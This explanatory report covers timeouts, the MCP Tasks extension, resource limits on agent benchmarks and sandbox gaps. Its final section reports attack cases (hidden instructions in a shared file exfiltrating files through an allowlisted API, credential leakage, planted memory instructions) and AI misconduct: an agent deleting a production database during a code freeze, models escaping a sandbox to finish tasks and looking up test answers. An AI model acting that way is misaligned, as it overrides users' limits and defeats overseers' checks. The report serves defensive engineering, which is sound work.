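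One of the 11 categories covers timeouts and cancellation. In the browser-automation project browser-use, a fixed 15-second limit ended a legitimate operation that was entering text into a page, because it took longer than the developer had expected. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, a program called the function that should stop a stream of results, but the stream kept running.

Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, of whom 44% had encountered timeout faults and 29% cancellation faults. In each group, more than half rated the fault major or critical. The researchers had invited about 1,200 people, so developers with bad experiences may be over-represented among those who responded.

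The same collection contains evidence for hard limits. In one project that runs code for agents, a tool call never finished and blocked everything behind it. Timeouts are also far from the most common problem. Of the 833 cases, 192 were faults in the tools themselves and 147 were mismatches between data and its declared format.

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, used a different sample and sorting method. They searched GitHub for programs built with MCP's Python development kit and narrowed 13,555 projects to 279. Language models helped them select and group 3,282 bug reports, of which 407 concerned MCP itself. They labelled these by hand and excluded 24 as too unclear, but some of the others described several faults, so the total came to 419 labels.

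Their categories depend on which part of the system contains the fault, so timeouts appear in several of them. Sixteen issues involved poor coordination between host and server, such as requests sent before the server was ready or long jobs that blocked later messages. Another eight involved slow or overloaded tools. Both groups included hangs and stalled connections as well as timeouts. Wrong addresses or settings caused some other timeouts.

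Raising a limit helps when a server is slow but working, but if the client is calling the wrong address, the user only waits longer for the error. Both collections contain only faults reported publicly on GitHub, so they can't be used to estimate how often each of these happens in daily use.

### An experiment with 1,350 runs

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) tests how agents cope with such faults. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the first taxonomy, built a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers and can alter, delay or withhold the servers' replies.

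To make the mixture realistic, they used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 MCP projects, and experts checked a sample of 117. The reported failures determined how often the program chose each fault:

| Injected fault | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|
| An error message in place of a result | 71.2% |
| A wrong or malformed result | 19.1% |
| A delay of 30 seconds, or no reply at all | 9.7% |

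Most faults were permanent, so once one began, it affected every later tool call in the run. The researchers ran 25 single-server tasks with two models in three agent frameworks. They ran each combination three times under each of three conditions: without the program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs in total.

The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to run. The larger one has about six times as many parameters. A third model scored the answers.

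| Measure | Program on, no faults | Program on, with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed by the 20B model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs completed by the 120B model | 96.9% | 91.1% |
| Average task score, out of 10 | 8.08 | 3.23 |

Agents nearly always completed their runs, but their answers were much worse. A run counted as completed if it ended with any answer, and in a few cases that answer was a refusal. The average score fell by 57% even among runs that completed under both conditions. An operator who monitored only completion rates would miss most of the drop in quality.

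Iannillo and colleagues report these results only for the whole mixture, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from delays and missing replies. Lost time may have contributed, since 18 of the 20 runs that the larger model failed to complete hit the 3,000-second limit on the whole run. But retries and slow model calls also use up that time.

The experiment provides even less evidence about how long a client should wait. The researchers kept the delay at 30 seconds so that a reply could still arrive before the connection's 60-second timeout. With LiveKit's default timeout of five seconds, the same delay would have looked like a failure.

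The larger and smaller models kept similar shares of their normal scores when faults appeared, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either. The larger model completed fewer runs with faults, but about half of that gap was already present without them. When it did finish, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's, at 3.68 against 3.26. Both models come from one family and are far from the strongest available in 2026, so the result doesn't rule out better recovery in newer systems.

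The agents' reactions are more relevant to retries. Across 1,302 failed or altered calls, they switched to another tool 57% of the time, called the same one again 21% of the time, and stopped using tools 22% of the time. In the reasoning examined, the agents never worked out whether a fault was permanent. They often guessed that they had formatted the request badly and tried again with a small change. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and one agent retried 12 times in a row.

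These habits are dangerous after a timeout. A server that detects repeated calls by comparing their arguments will miss a retry if the agent has slightly rewritten them. An agent that switches tools might e-mail an invitation to a meeting that the calendar tool has already arranged. The host could prevent both problems by withholding the tool that timed out, and any others with the same effect, until it has checked whether the first attempt succeeded.

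### Polling by the model

An agent can avoid one long wait by starting a job and checking on it later. Microsoft's sample server does this with two tools. The first starts a slow calculation, waits briefly, and returns either the result or, if the calculation hasn't finished, a job number. The second takes that number and reports whether the job is running, finished or failed. This works with any client because each call is short.

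The weakness is that the model has to remember the job number and keep checking on the job. If it invents a number, the second tool reports that no such job exists or, worse, returns someone else's job if the server doesn't check who made the request. Bansal and Chang report that one team at Amazon found its model making up job names. Agents using a research tool would check once, say they were waiting, and end their turn, doing nothing more until the user wrote again. Each check also requires a model call, which uses tokens.

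### How the Tasks extension works

The Tasks extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moves this job from the model to the client's software. A task here is a single tool call that the server runs in the background. MCP's proposal for the extension sets out the steps, and Vaswani (2026) demonstrates them in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, using a tool that writes a report.

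1. **The client calls the tool.** It includes a flag in the request to show that it supports tasks. The server may not return a task to a client that leaves out the flag.
2. **The server returns a handle.** It can answer normally if the work is quick. Otherwise, it saves a record of the task and replies at once with an ID, the status `working`, an expiry time and a suggested interval between checks. In Vaswani's example, the expiry time is five minutes and the interval one second.
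3. **The client polls.** It sends `tasks/get` with the ID at about the suggested interval. The model doesn't take part, so polling uses no tokens.
4. **The server may ask for input.** The status changes to `input_required`, and the next reply contains the question. The client gets an answer from the user and sends it in a `tasks/update` message, and the work continues.
5. **The task ends.** A `completed` task includes the tool's result in the status reply, a `failed` one includes a protocol error, and a `cancelled` one has stopped early.

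The host still has to read the result, because `completed` doesn't always mean success. If the tool runs but can't do what the agent asked, it returns a result with an error flag, and the task counts as completed. The status `failed` is only for errors in the protocol's own messages. A host that passed only the status `completed` to the model could make a failed booking look like a success.

If the legitimate 480-second video conversion runs as a task, the client's 60-second timeout applies to the first reply and to each status check, all of which should take well under a second. The conversion can then run for eight minutes without triggering the timeout. If the network fails halfway through, the client can reconnect and check the status using the same task ID. The protocol recommends that clients save task IDs to disk so that they can do this even after a crash.

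Polling therefore removes most of the uncertainty about a call that has stopped sending updates. But a status of `working` doesn't prove progress, since a server stuck in a loop can return it indefinitely. The extension also doesn't support progress messages for tasks, so the client can't apply the usual idle timeout and needs its own deadline for the whole task.

The extension also carries a small risk of duplicate tasks at the start. The server creates the ID, so if its first reply is lost, the client has no ID to ask about and may start a second task by calling again. In Bansal and Chang's original design, the caller chose the ID, so the server could recognise a repeat by checking whether it had seen that ID before. The proposal allowed this check but didn't require it, and didn't tell the server to return the earlier task. Under the current design, a tool with serious side effects still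 needs a separate request identifier.

### From experimental feature to extension

Bansal and Chang submitted their proposal in October 2025, and tasks became an experimental part of the protocol's core in the revision of 25 November 2025. Developers who tried them ran into problems, and the revision of 28 July 2026 replaced that version with an official extension. Vaswani compares the two:

| Feature | November 2025 | July 2026 |
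|---|---|---|
| Place in the protocol | Experimental part of the core | Separate extension |
| Who decides to create a task | The client, for each request | The server, if the client supports tasks |
| Checking for support | Several checks, including one for each tool | One flag |
| Getting the result | A separate request that waits for it | Part of the final status reply |
| Questions during the work | The client keeps a connection open | The client answers in a separate message |
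| Listing tasks | Available | Removed |
| Reply to a cancellation | The task's current state | An acknowledgement only |

Under the old rules, a client had to fetch the tool list to determine which tools accepted tasks. Keeping a connection open for questions was a bigger problem, because it brought back the long wait that tasks were supposed to remove.

Letting callers list tasks was a security risk because some servers can't reliably tell callers apart, so they can't be sure to show each caller only its own tasks. These servers could have tied tasks to sessions until the protocol abolished sessions. Without a list, a caller can reach a task only through its ID. The server must make that ID too hard to guess and check the caller's permission each time.

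The two versions aren't compatible, so software that supports both has to handle them separately. In July 2026, Microsoft wrote that support in clients and development kits was still in progress and recommended the two-tool method in the meantime. The protocol's maintainers intend to move the extension into the core once it is stable and widely used.

### Limits on work in the background

One objection to tasks is that they let work continue past the client's limits. A client can cancel an ordinary remote call by closing the connection. With a task, the first exchange ends normally as soon as the client receives the task's handle, so the server gets no signal to stop if the client then disappears. This would make the start-and-disconnect attack that SecurityWeek reported easier.

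The server that runs background tasks should enforce the limits on them. It needs a maximum running time for each task, after which it kills the process doing the work. It also needs to cap that process's memory and processor use, and it should limit how many unfinished tasks each caller may have. A gateway that counts only tool calls can't do this well, because starting an hour of work counts as one call.

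The expiry time in the handle doesn't replace any of these. Once it passes, the server may mark the task as failed and later delete it, but the protocol doesn't require the server to stop the process. An expiry time that is too short can also cause the problem that tasks are meant to solve. The clock starts when the server creates the task, so with the five-minute expiry in Vaswani's example, the server could discard the 480-second video conversion after 300 seconds. The server should set the expiry time longer than the maximum running time, with a margin for the client to collect the result.

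The client can still set a deadline for each task and send `tasks/cancel` when it passes. A host should also send this request for every open task when the agent's run ends, or a job may keep changing files after the user thinks the agent has finished. However, the server only has to acknowledge the request and, according to the Model Context Protocol's proposal, "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client is allowed to stop tracking the task once it has requested cancellation, but before repeating an action with a side effect, it should keep polling until the task has ended. The status `cancelled` confirms that the work has ended only if the server sets it after the process has stopped.

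An abandoned task is harder to stop if the client has lost its ID. Since the extension has no list of tasks, neither the user nor a restarted host can look the ID up. Owotogbe and colleagues found a similar fault in an existing project, where a program kept crawling web pages in the background after its progress had disappeared from the user's screen. A gateway could reduce the risk by recording each task handle that passes through it and cancelling tasks that run too long.

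Killing a local server doesn't stop work that it has passed to an online service. Revoking a remote server's access token may block further changes to an online account but leaves the computation running. Only the server's operator can be sure of stopping the computation, so the maximum running time has to take effect automatically.

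## What tight limits cost in completed tasks

Stopping a job at a limit saves time and money if the job was going to fail anyway, but if it would have succeeded a minute later, the user loses the result and still pays for the unfinished work. The dispute over tight limits is largely about how often each happens. Benchmarks offer the best evidence, because researchers can run the same tasks under different limits and count how many the agent completes. Progent's rules on operations cause few ordinary tasks to fail, but limits on memory and time can cause more failures.

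### Anthropic's experiment with processor and memory limits

The clearest test is in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), which used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each task is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent solves.

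When Anthropic first ran Terminal-Bench on its own Kubernetes cluster, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench specifies an amount of memory and processor time for each task, and the cluster used that amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, so a momentary spike in memory could kill a container. The leaderboard's sandbox let containers briefly exceed the specified amount.

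Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p below 0.01) |

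The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect. A value of 0.40 means chance could easily explain the difference, and a value below 0.01 means it probably can't.

Anthropic found that extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. In most of these runs, the agent was exploring and wasn't on the way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. This supports the view that limits mainly stop hopeless work, but it doesn't prove that no successful runs were lost. Scores in this range differed by just under 2 points, while infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points. If that difference were a real gain, about half of the runs saved from crashing would have succeeded.

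Beyond three times the specified amount, errors dropped by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can't explain the whole gain. According to Anthropic, the agent could then use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The same limit can therefore make one model fail the task without affecting another.

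Anthropic also varied the memory available for 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, with ten attempts at each problem. Scores rose with every increase in memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. A smaller effect is expected because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. The main result went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

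### Removing the time limits as well

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, tested 13 models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, first with the benchmark's time and memory limits and then without them. Each model attempted every task five times in each setting. All 13 did better without the limits. The table shows the results for seven of them.

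| Model | Success with limits | Success without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain from extra time as 5–10 points, but six of the 13 models gained less than five, and the average was 5.6. Each success rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the ranking of the gains is uncertain. The two weakest models gained the least, which makes sense because extra time doesn't help with a task a model can't do.

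Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that agents solved reliably without them. The paper names five, including one that trains a text classifier and one that builds the game Doom for an unusual processor. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so five tasks that went from never solved to always solved would add 5.6 points, as much as the average gain. An average loss of this size can therefore come from a limit that has no effect on most tasks but makes agents fail a few nearly every time. An operator whose agents mainly train models would lose far more than 5.6 points.

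The experiment removed both limits together, so it can't show exactly how much each one reduced task completion. The repeated timeouts suggest that the time limit mattered more. Gupta and colleagues add that package downloads, slow replies from the model and retries use up the time available for the task. A busy network may make an otherwise adequate time limit too short.

The number of tasks an agent loses to a time limit also depends on the software around the model. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but replaced OpenAI's Codex software with a simpler program called Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the agent with the simpler program could do the work but needed longer.

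### Eight hours for every task

In August 2026, Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's approach. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. According to Terminal-Bench, leading models now rarely or never time out, and most remaining errors are model refusals or replies that exceed the maximum length.

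Even a very long limit can cut off an unusually inefficient model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, still sometimes timed out, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 in the update, so it's unclear how many extra tasks agents completed because of the longer limit. Gian Segato wrote Anthropic's study and also ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench, so the update isn't an independent check on Anthropic's findings.

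Terminal-Bench's maintainers had already learned that time limits need to be the same for everyone. According to *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), they asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its scores with the correct timeouts. The developers did so, and OB-1 returned to first place.

### Why long runs fail more often

One argument for tight limits is that long agent runs usually fail. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that long runs often accounted for a large share of the failures, but warns that this doesn't show what effect a different limit would have, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

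Some long runs would fail even with looser limits. *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on MCP servers, found that the model Kimi K2 frequently reached the turn limit, often because it kept repeating tool calls. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out in every condition, even after the researchers raised the limits to an hour.

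Other runs reach the limit because the model is slow. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 30 minutes for everyday online tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of time in 2.0% of its runs and GLM-5 in 48.4%. GLM-5's successful runs typically took about 18 minutes, compared with ten for Haiku's, so the limit probably stopped some slower GLM-5 runs that would also have succeeded.

Counting timeouts can overstate the number of lost tasks, because a run that times out may already have produced what the task required. Harbor Hub, a site that publishes benchmark runs, lists three successful attempts by GPT-5.4 to extract a list of moves from a video. One finished in under nine minutes and another in 27. The third timed out after more than 35 minutes but received full marks, because the files it had already produced passed the test.

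### Success at different time and call limits

Several benchmarks report success at more than one limit:

- *CheckerBench* (2026) asks agents to write programs that find bugs in source code. The researchers recorded runs of 300 tasks under 21 combinations of model and agent software, then counted only the solutions that were ready by each cutoff.
- *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether an agent can work out what people in a conversation are referring to. It varied the number of tool calls allowed to Gemini 3 Flash.
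- *The Default Trap* (2026) includes airline customer-service tasks and counts how many the agent has completed after a given number of model replies.
- *DSAgentBench* (2026) tests data-science work on a computer and varied the number of steps.

| Benchmark | Tightest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CheckerBench* | 7.24% at 10 minutes | 26.05% at 30 minutes | 32.30% at 50 minutes |
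| *You Know What I Mean* | 23.21% at 1 call | 63.93% at 6 calls | 73.93% at 16 calls |
| *The Default Trap*, without a plan | 7.7% at 10 replies | 30.8% at 20 replies | 30.8% at 60 replies |
| *DSAgentBench* | 24.54% at 15 steps | – | 25.81% at 50 steps |

As limits loosen, success rises steeply and then levels off at a point that depends on the task. In *DSAgentBench*, 15 steps were nearly enough. In *CheckerBench*, a ten-minute limit would have lost more than three-quarters of the successes that agents reached within 50 minutes.

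The average number of calls is a poor guide to the right limit. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from databases of linked facts. With a limit of ten calls, the agent used up its calls before answering 62 of 148 questions in one set and 118 of 258 in another. With a limit of 30, those numbers fell to 3 and 11, and accuracy stopped improving. The agent averaged only about 11 to 13 turns per question, so the limit had to be more than twice the average to cover the harder questions.

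Beyond the point where results level off, a higher limit may change nothing because the agent never reaches it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100, and its accuracy barely changed.

It also matters which limit an agent hits. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), most failures came when the agent hit a limit set by its software. Success fell sharply when the model had to choose from a long list of tools. In the six configurations that most often cut replies short, allowing replies 16 times as long removed most of that drop. An operator who saw only the failures might have allowed more tool calls, which wouldn't have helped a model whose replies were being cut off.

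### From whole environments to one tool server

Most of these experiments limit an entire run or the container where an agent does all its work. In Anthropic's experiment, exceeding the memory limit could end the whole attempt. An MCP host usually keeps running when one of its tool servers fails. The 6-point loss is therefore evidence that tight limits can stop useful work, but not an estimate of how much limiting one server would reduce task completion.

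Direct measurements of single tools are scarcer. The most useful comes from *MASTA* (2026), in which agents write models of security protocols and check them with a program called Tamarin. Each check had a 300-second limit. Only 29 checks (1.85%) timed out, affecting 14 of the 149 tasks, and no task reached the separate one-hour limit. An isolated timeout delayed the agent by a few minutes but did not end the task, and it gave the agent useful feedback for revising its model and running the check again. In one case, two checks that had timed out later finished in about 254 and 129 seconds.

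In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a language model translates logic puzzles into programs for a solver to run. For two of its benchmarks, each program had a time limit of 20 or 30 seconds. Only seven of 21,200 programs timed out, so the limit had almost no effect on accuracy. The same limit would have stopped the two Tamarin checks that took over two minutes.

Neither study varied the tool's timeout alone, so neither produced a curve like those for whole runs. *ToolBottleneckBench* lists varying the call limit and testing live tool servers as future work.

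*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) measured calls to four common MCP servers, which tell the time, fetch web pages, query a small database and read code history. The median times ranged from 1.2 to 18.4 milliseconds, so a 30-second timeout is over 1,600 times as long as the slowest median. A median doesn't show rare slow calls, but in *MCP Bridge* (2025), the slowest 1% of calls took only slightly longer than typical ones for most operations. Starting the servers took much longer, at 8.7 seconds for all four in that test. A timeout that includes startup therefore needs to be longer than one for a server that is already running.

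A server that runs shell commands is harder to limit. In the recordings by Zheng and colleagues, reading or editing a file took less than half a second on average, shell commands took four to six seconds, and calls that handed work to a second agent took about 18 seconds. Memory use depended more on the command than on the tool. With one of the two models, test suites added 518 megabytes or less in 95% of cases, while Git commands added an average of 13.5 megabytes. A single memory limit for the shell tool would be far too loose for Git or too tight for the tests.

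A tight limit on one call can also leave time for the rest of the task. *AdaPRA* (2026) warns its data-science agent that a large timeout on a shell command disables the check for commands that produce no output, so one slow command could use up the entire attempt. It tells the agent to stop a long command after, for example, 600 seconds and try something simpler.

### An example with 1,000 calls

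This example uses invented numbers to show how an operator can compare timeouts when choosing one for a single tool. Of 1,000 calls, 950 finish within 30 seconds, 40 take between 30 and 300 seconds, and ten never finish.

| Timeout | Good calls lost | Time spent on the ten hung calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40 | 300 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 0 | 3,000 seconds |
| 3,600 seconds | 0 | 36,000 seconds |

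Raising the timeout from 30 to 300 seconds saves 40 good calls and adds 2,700 seconds of waiting on hung calls, or 67.5 seconds for each call saved. Ignoring the time the good calls take, this is worthwhile if a result is worth more than that wait. Raising the timeout further to an hour saves no more calls and adds more than nine hours of waiting.

A tight timeout may affect a larger share of tasks than of individual calls. With a 30-second timeout, 4% of calls are good ones that the client cuts off. If a task needs 20 calls and slow calls occur independently, the chance of at least one such cutoff is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. But slow calls tend to cluster in the same tasks, as they did in *MASTA*, and an agent can recover from some timeouts. The share of failed tasks could therefore be much lower than 56%, but the operator has to measure it.

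### Measuring first and tightening afterwards

An operator who starts with the 30-second timeout sees only 50 timeouts. The records don't show that 40 of these calls would have finished, because the client stopped all 50 at the same moment. The same problem arises with a memory limit that kills a program before it reaches its peak. It is therefore better to start with loose limits and tighten them:

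1. **Run representative tasks with ample headroom.** Give each call much more time and memory than it should need, but keep a distant ceiling so that hung calls eventually end. Repeat each task, because agents vary. One task that Zheng and colleagues ran three times took 222, 259 and 402 seconds.
2. **Record each call separately.** Note the tool, the time, the peak memory and whether the whole task succeeded. For a shell tool, record the type of command as well.
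3. **Test possible limits on the records.** Count how many useful calls each limit would have stopped, as *CheckerBench* did for whole runs. This is cheap because it needs no new runs.
4. **Run the tasks again with progressively tighter limits.** Old records can't show whether an agent would recover from a timeout or keep repeating the call.
5. **Stop when completion falls by more than the acceptable amount.** Go back to the previous setting and keep some margin above it. Repeat the measurements after a change of model, tools or hardware.

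The fifth step needs enough runs to detect a loss. If a share *p* of runs succeeds and each setting has *n* runs, the margin of error for the difference between two settings is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The tests by Gupta and colleagues used 445 runs per setting, which gives a margin of error of about 6.6 points at a success rate of 50%. A tighter limit could therefore lower the success rate by five points without the operator noticing. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 4,800 runs per setting. Comparing results task by task reduces that number, because the difficulty of the tasks then affects both settings equally. A small company with a few hundred test runs can detect a disastrous limit but not a slightly harmful one, so it has good reason to set looser limits.

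Anthropic similarly recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the specified resources met that condition and removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Anthropic expects the appropriate multiple to vary between benchmarks.

Limits can also differ between tasks. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can write mathematical proofs about low-level code, sets each problem's timeout from repeated runs of a proof known to be correct. The timeouts range from two minutes to three hours, so faster problems don't get as much time as the slowest one needs. In *MathlibPR* (2026), Codex had 900 seconds for each item but never took more than 300 to complete one. A limit slightly above 300 seconds would have kept every completed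 result and stopped stuck runs nearly ten minutes earlier.

The operator should take the measurements using trusted inputs, with the server in a sandbox. Otherwise, an attacker could slow down calls or inflate memory use while the limits are loose, and the operator would then set permanent limits high enough to allow the attack.

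## Harm within the limits, and limits that fail to apply

A limit that stops few tasks from being completed is worth having only if it also prevents harm. Even when a limit is set as intended, an agent may do damage without exceeding it, or the limit may not be in force when the agent runs. Both failures are easy to miss because the agent carries on as usual, with no error message.

### The gap between a policy and the user's intent

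Bühler and colleagues, who built AgentBound, concede that access control can't prevent an attack that stays within the policy. They call this the "semantic gap". Policies use terms that software can check, such as file paths, addresses, tool names and amounts, which only approximate what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to an accountant. A rule can restrict the mail tool to the accountant's address, but it won't stop the agent from pasting another client's records into the message.

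A better policy could prevent some of the harm that agents do within their limits. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. No attacker was involved; the agent had access to the database and was confused by empty inputs. Giving the agent read-only access would have let the database enforce the freeze.

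In other cases, the harmful call looks just like the one the user wants. A refund to the wrong customer uses the same tool, service and password as a refund to the right one. A rule can separate them only if it has reliable data on who is owed money. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance excludes harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility.

Better models may not solve this problem. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody spelled out. Its own models have left a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

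### Two leaks through permitted paths

Anthropic describes two cases in which data left through a path its defences allowed. In one, a phishing exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The agent was allowed to read the credentials file and use the network, so it broke no rule. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

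In the other case, a network limit was in place and worked as designed. Claude Cowork sends its traffic through a proxy that compares each destination with an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't run without it. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude use an attacker's access key to upload the user's other files through this API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy didn't block such uploads because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

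Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits everything the destination can do, whereas it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An agent given access to a mail service to contact one colleague can also message strangers, unless another rule restricts the recipients.

Long allowlists make this problem worse. GitLab offers customers a list of more than 150 recommended domains, mostly for package registries and development tools, which is off by default. The list includes large code-hosting and cloud-storage services where anyone can open an account, so an agent that needs to download one package may also be able to upload data. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that data could leave through these domains.

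An approved service is also dangerous if someone takes it over. GitLab points out that an agent that controls such a service can use the service's own connections, and InfoQ (2026) compares the allowlist in this situation to a bridge. A sandbox with three approved services may therefore give an agent a path to many more systems, and its operator may not know which ones.

### Changes that take effect later

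A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but the files the program writes remain afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves a gap in the Codex defaults, which let the agent change most files in the project folder. For example, the agent could alter a code formatter installed there. If the user's editor runs the formatter on every save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox. Git often ignores the folder for installed packages, so the alteration may not appear in its list of changes.

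Codex keeps a few sensitive folders read-only, but it can't protect every file this way because its purpose is to change code. Even the program that the user asked for will eventually run somewhere. Users can reduce the risk by reviewing changes, including those in folders that Git ignores, reinstalling packages from their original source, and running the finished program in another sandbox. Confining the whole editor, as NVIDIA recommends, would cover the tools that the editor starts. OpenAI relies partly on the model's training to prevent harmful actions that its sandbox still permits.

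Planted text can also affect later sessions. If a planted instruction gets into an agent's saved notes, it will load again each time the agent starts, so killing the tool server or ending the session doesn't remove it. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, and expects that agents will increasingly need to scan stored text for such instructions when a session begins.

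### Flows that run without the sandbox

In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents had reached outside systems despite network restrictions meant to prevent it. A restriction can also look correct in a settings file but have no effect on the running program.

GitLab's sandbox is an example of a limit that can fail to apply. GitLab's agents work in automated jobs called flows. A flow runs in the sandbox only if the job's software image includes the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the flow runs on a GitLab runner (a machine that executes such jobs), and the job has permission to create the isolated view of users and files that the sandbox needs.

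If one of these conditions fails, the flow runs anyway by default. A warning appears in the job's log, but the network rules no longer apply, so the flow can contact any address the runner can reach. GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which administrators and top-level group owners can turn on.

| Situation | Default | With the new setting on |
|---|---|---|
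| The sandbox starts | The flow runs with its restrictions | The flow runs with its restrictions |
| The runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox | The flow runs without restrictions, with a warning in the log | The job fails |
| A project supplies its own image or setup commands | Protection depends on what the project has installed | The job fails if it finds no runtime, but GitLab can't guarantee isolation |

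Individual projects can't turn off the requirement. However, GitLab checks for the runtime by looking for a command called `srt`, and a project with its own image or setup commands controls which program has that name. In such projects, the setting catches accidents but may not stop someone who deliberately replaces the runtime.

### Code that runs before the limit applies

A working sandbox offers no protection until it starts. In GitLab's flows, a project's setup commands run first, outside the sandbox. GitLab warns that these commands can access every environment variable in the job, including the access token of the user who started the flow. Anyone who can change the commands can therefore influence what runs with another person's access. GitLab advises projects to keep the commands short and require a security reviewer to approve changes.

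Claude Code had a similar weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could run a command before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

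A system can also be designed to allow exceptions to its limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval could lead this process to run a command without the restrictions. Cowork's original design had no such process, so no part of the system could grant an exception.

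### Stopping work or running without protection

When protection breaks down, a system can either stop the work, which engineers call failing closed, or continue without protection, which they call failing open. GitLab's flows fail open by default and fail closed with the new setting. GitLab chose this default so that flows keep running while the warning alerts the team.

This is a reasonable choice for low-risk work. A missing permission on a runner doesn't mean that an attack is under way, and most unprotected flows will do no harm. But the warning is in the log of a job that otherwise looks successful, and people seldom read such logs, whereas they would notice a failed job.

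Suppose a company runs 10,000 flows a month and the sandbox fails to start in 1% of them. Failing closed delays those 100 flows, while failing open lets them run unprotected. If one flow in 1,000 meets an attack that the sandbox would have blocked, failing open will allow an average of one successful attack every ten months. Failing closed therefore delays 1,000 flows for each attack it prevents, which is worthwhile if an attack does more harm than 1,000 delays.

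The calculation assumes that attacks and sandbox failures are unrelated. An attacker who can change a project's image can cause the failure that removes the protection, which makes failing open much more dangerous. The possible loss also differs between flows. If the sandbox fails, a flow that summarises public documents without any credentials can reasonably continue, but one that can publish software to customers should stop.

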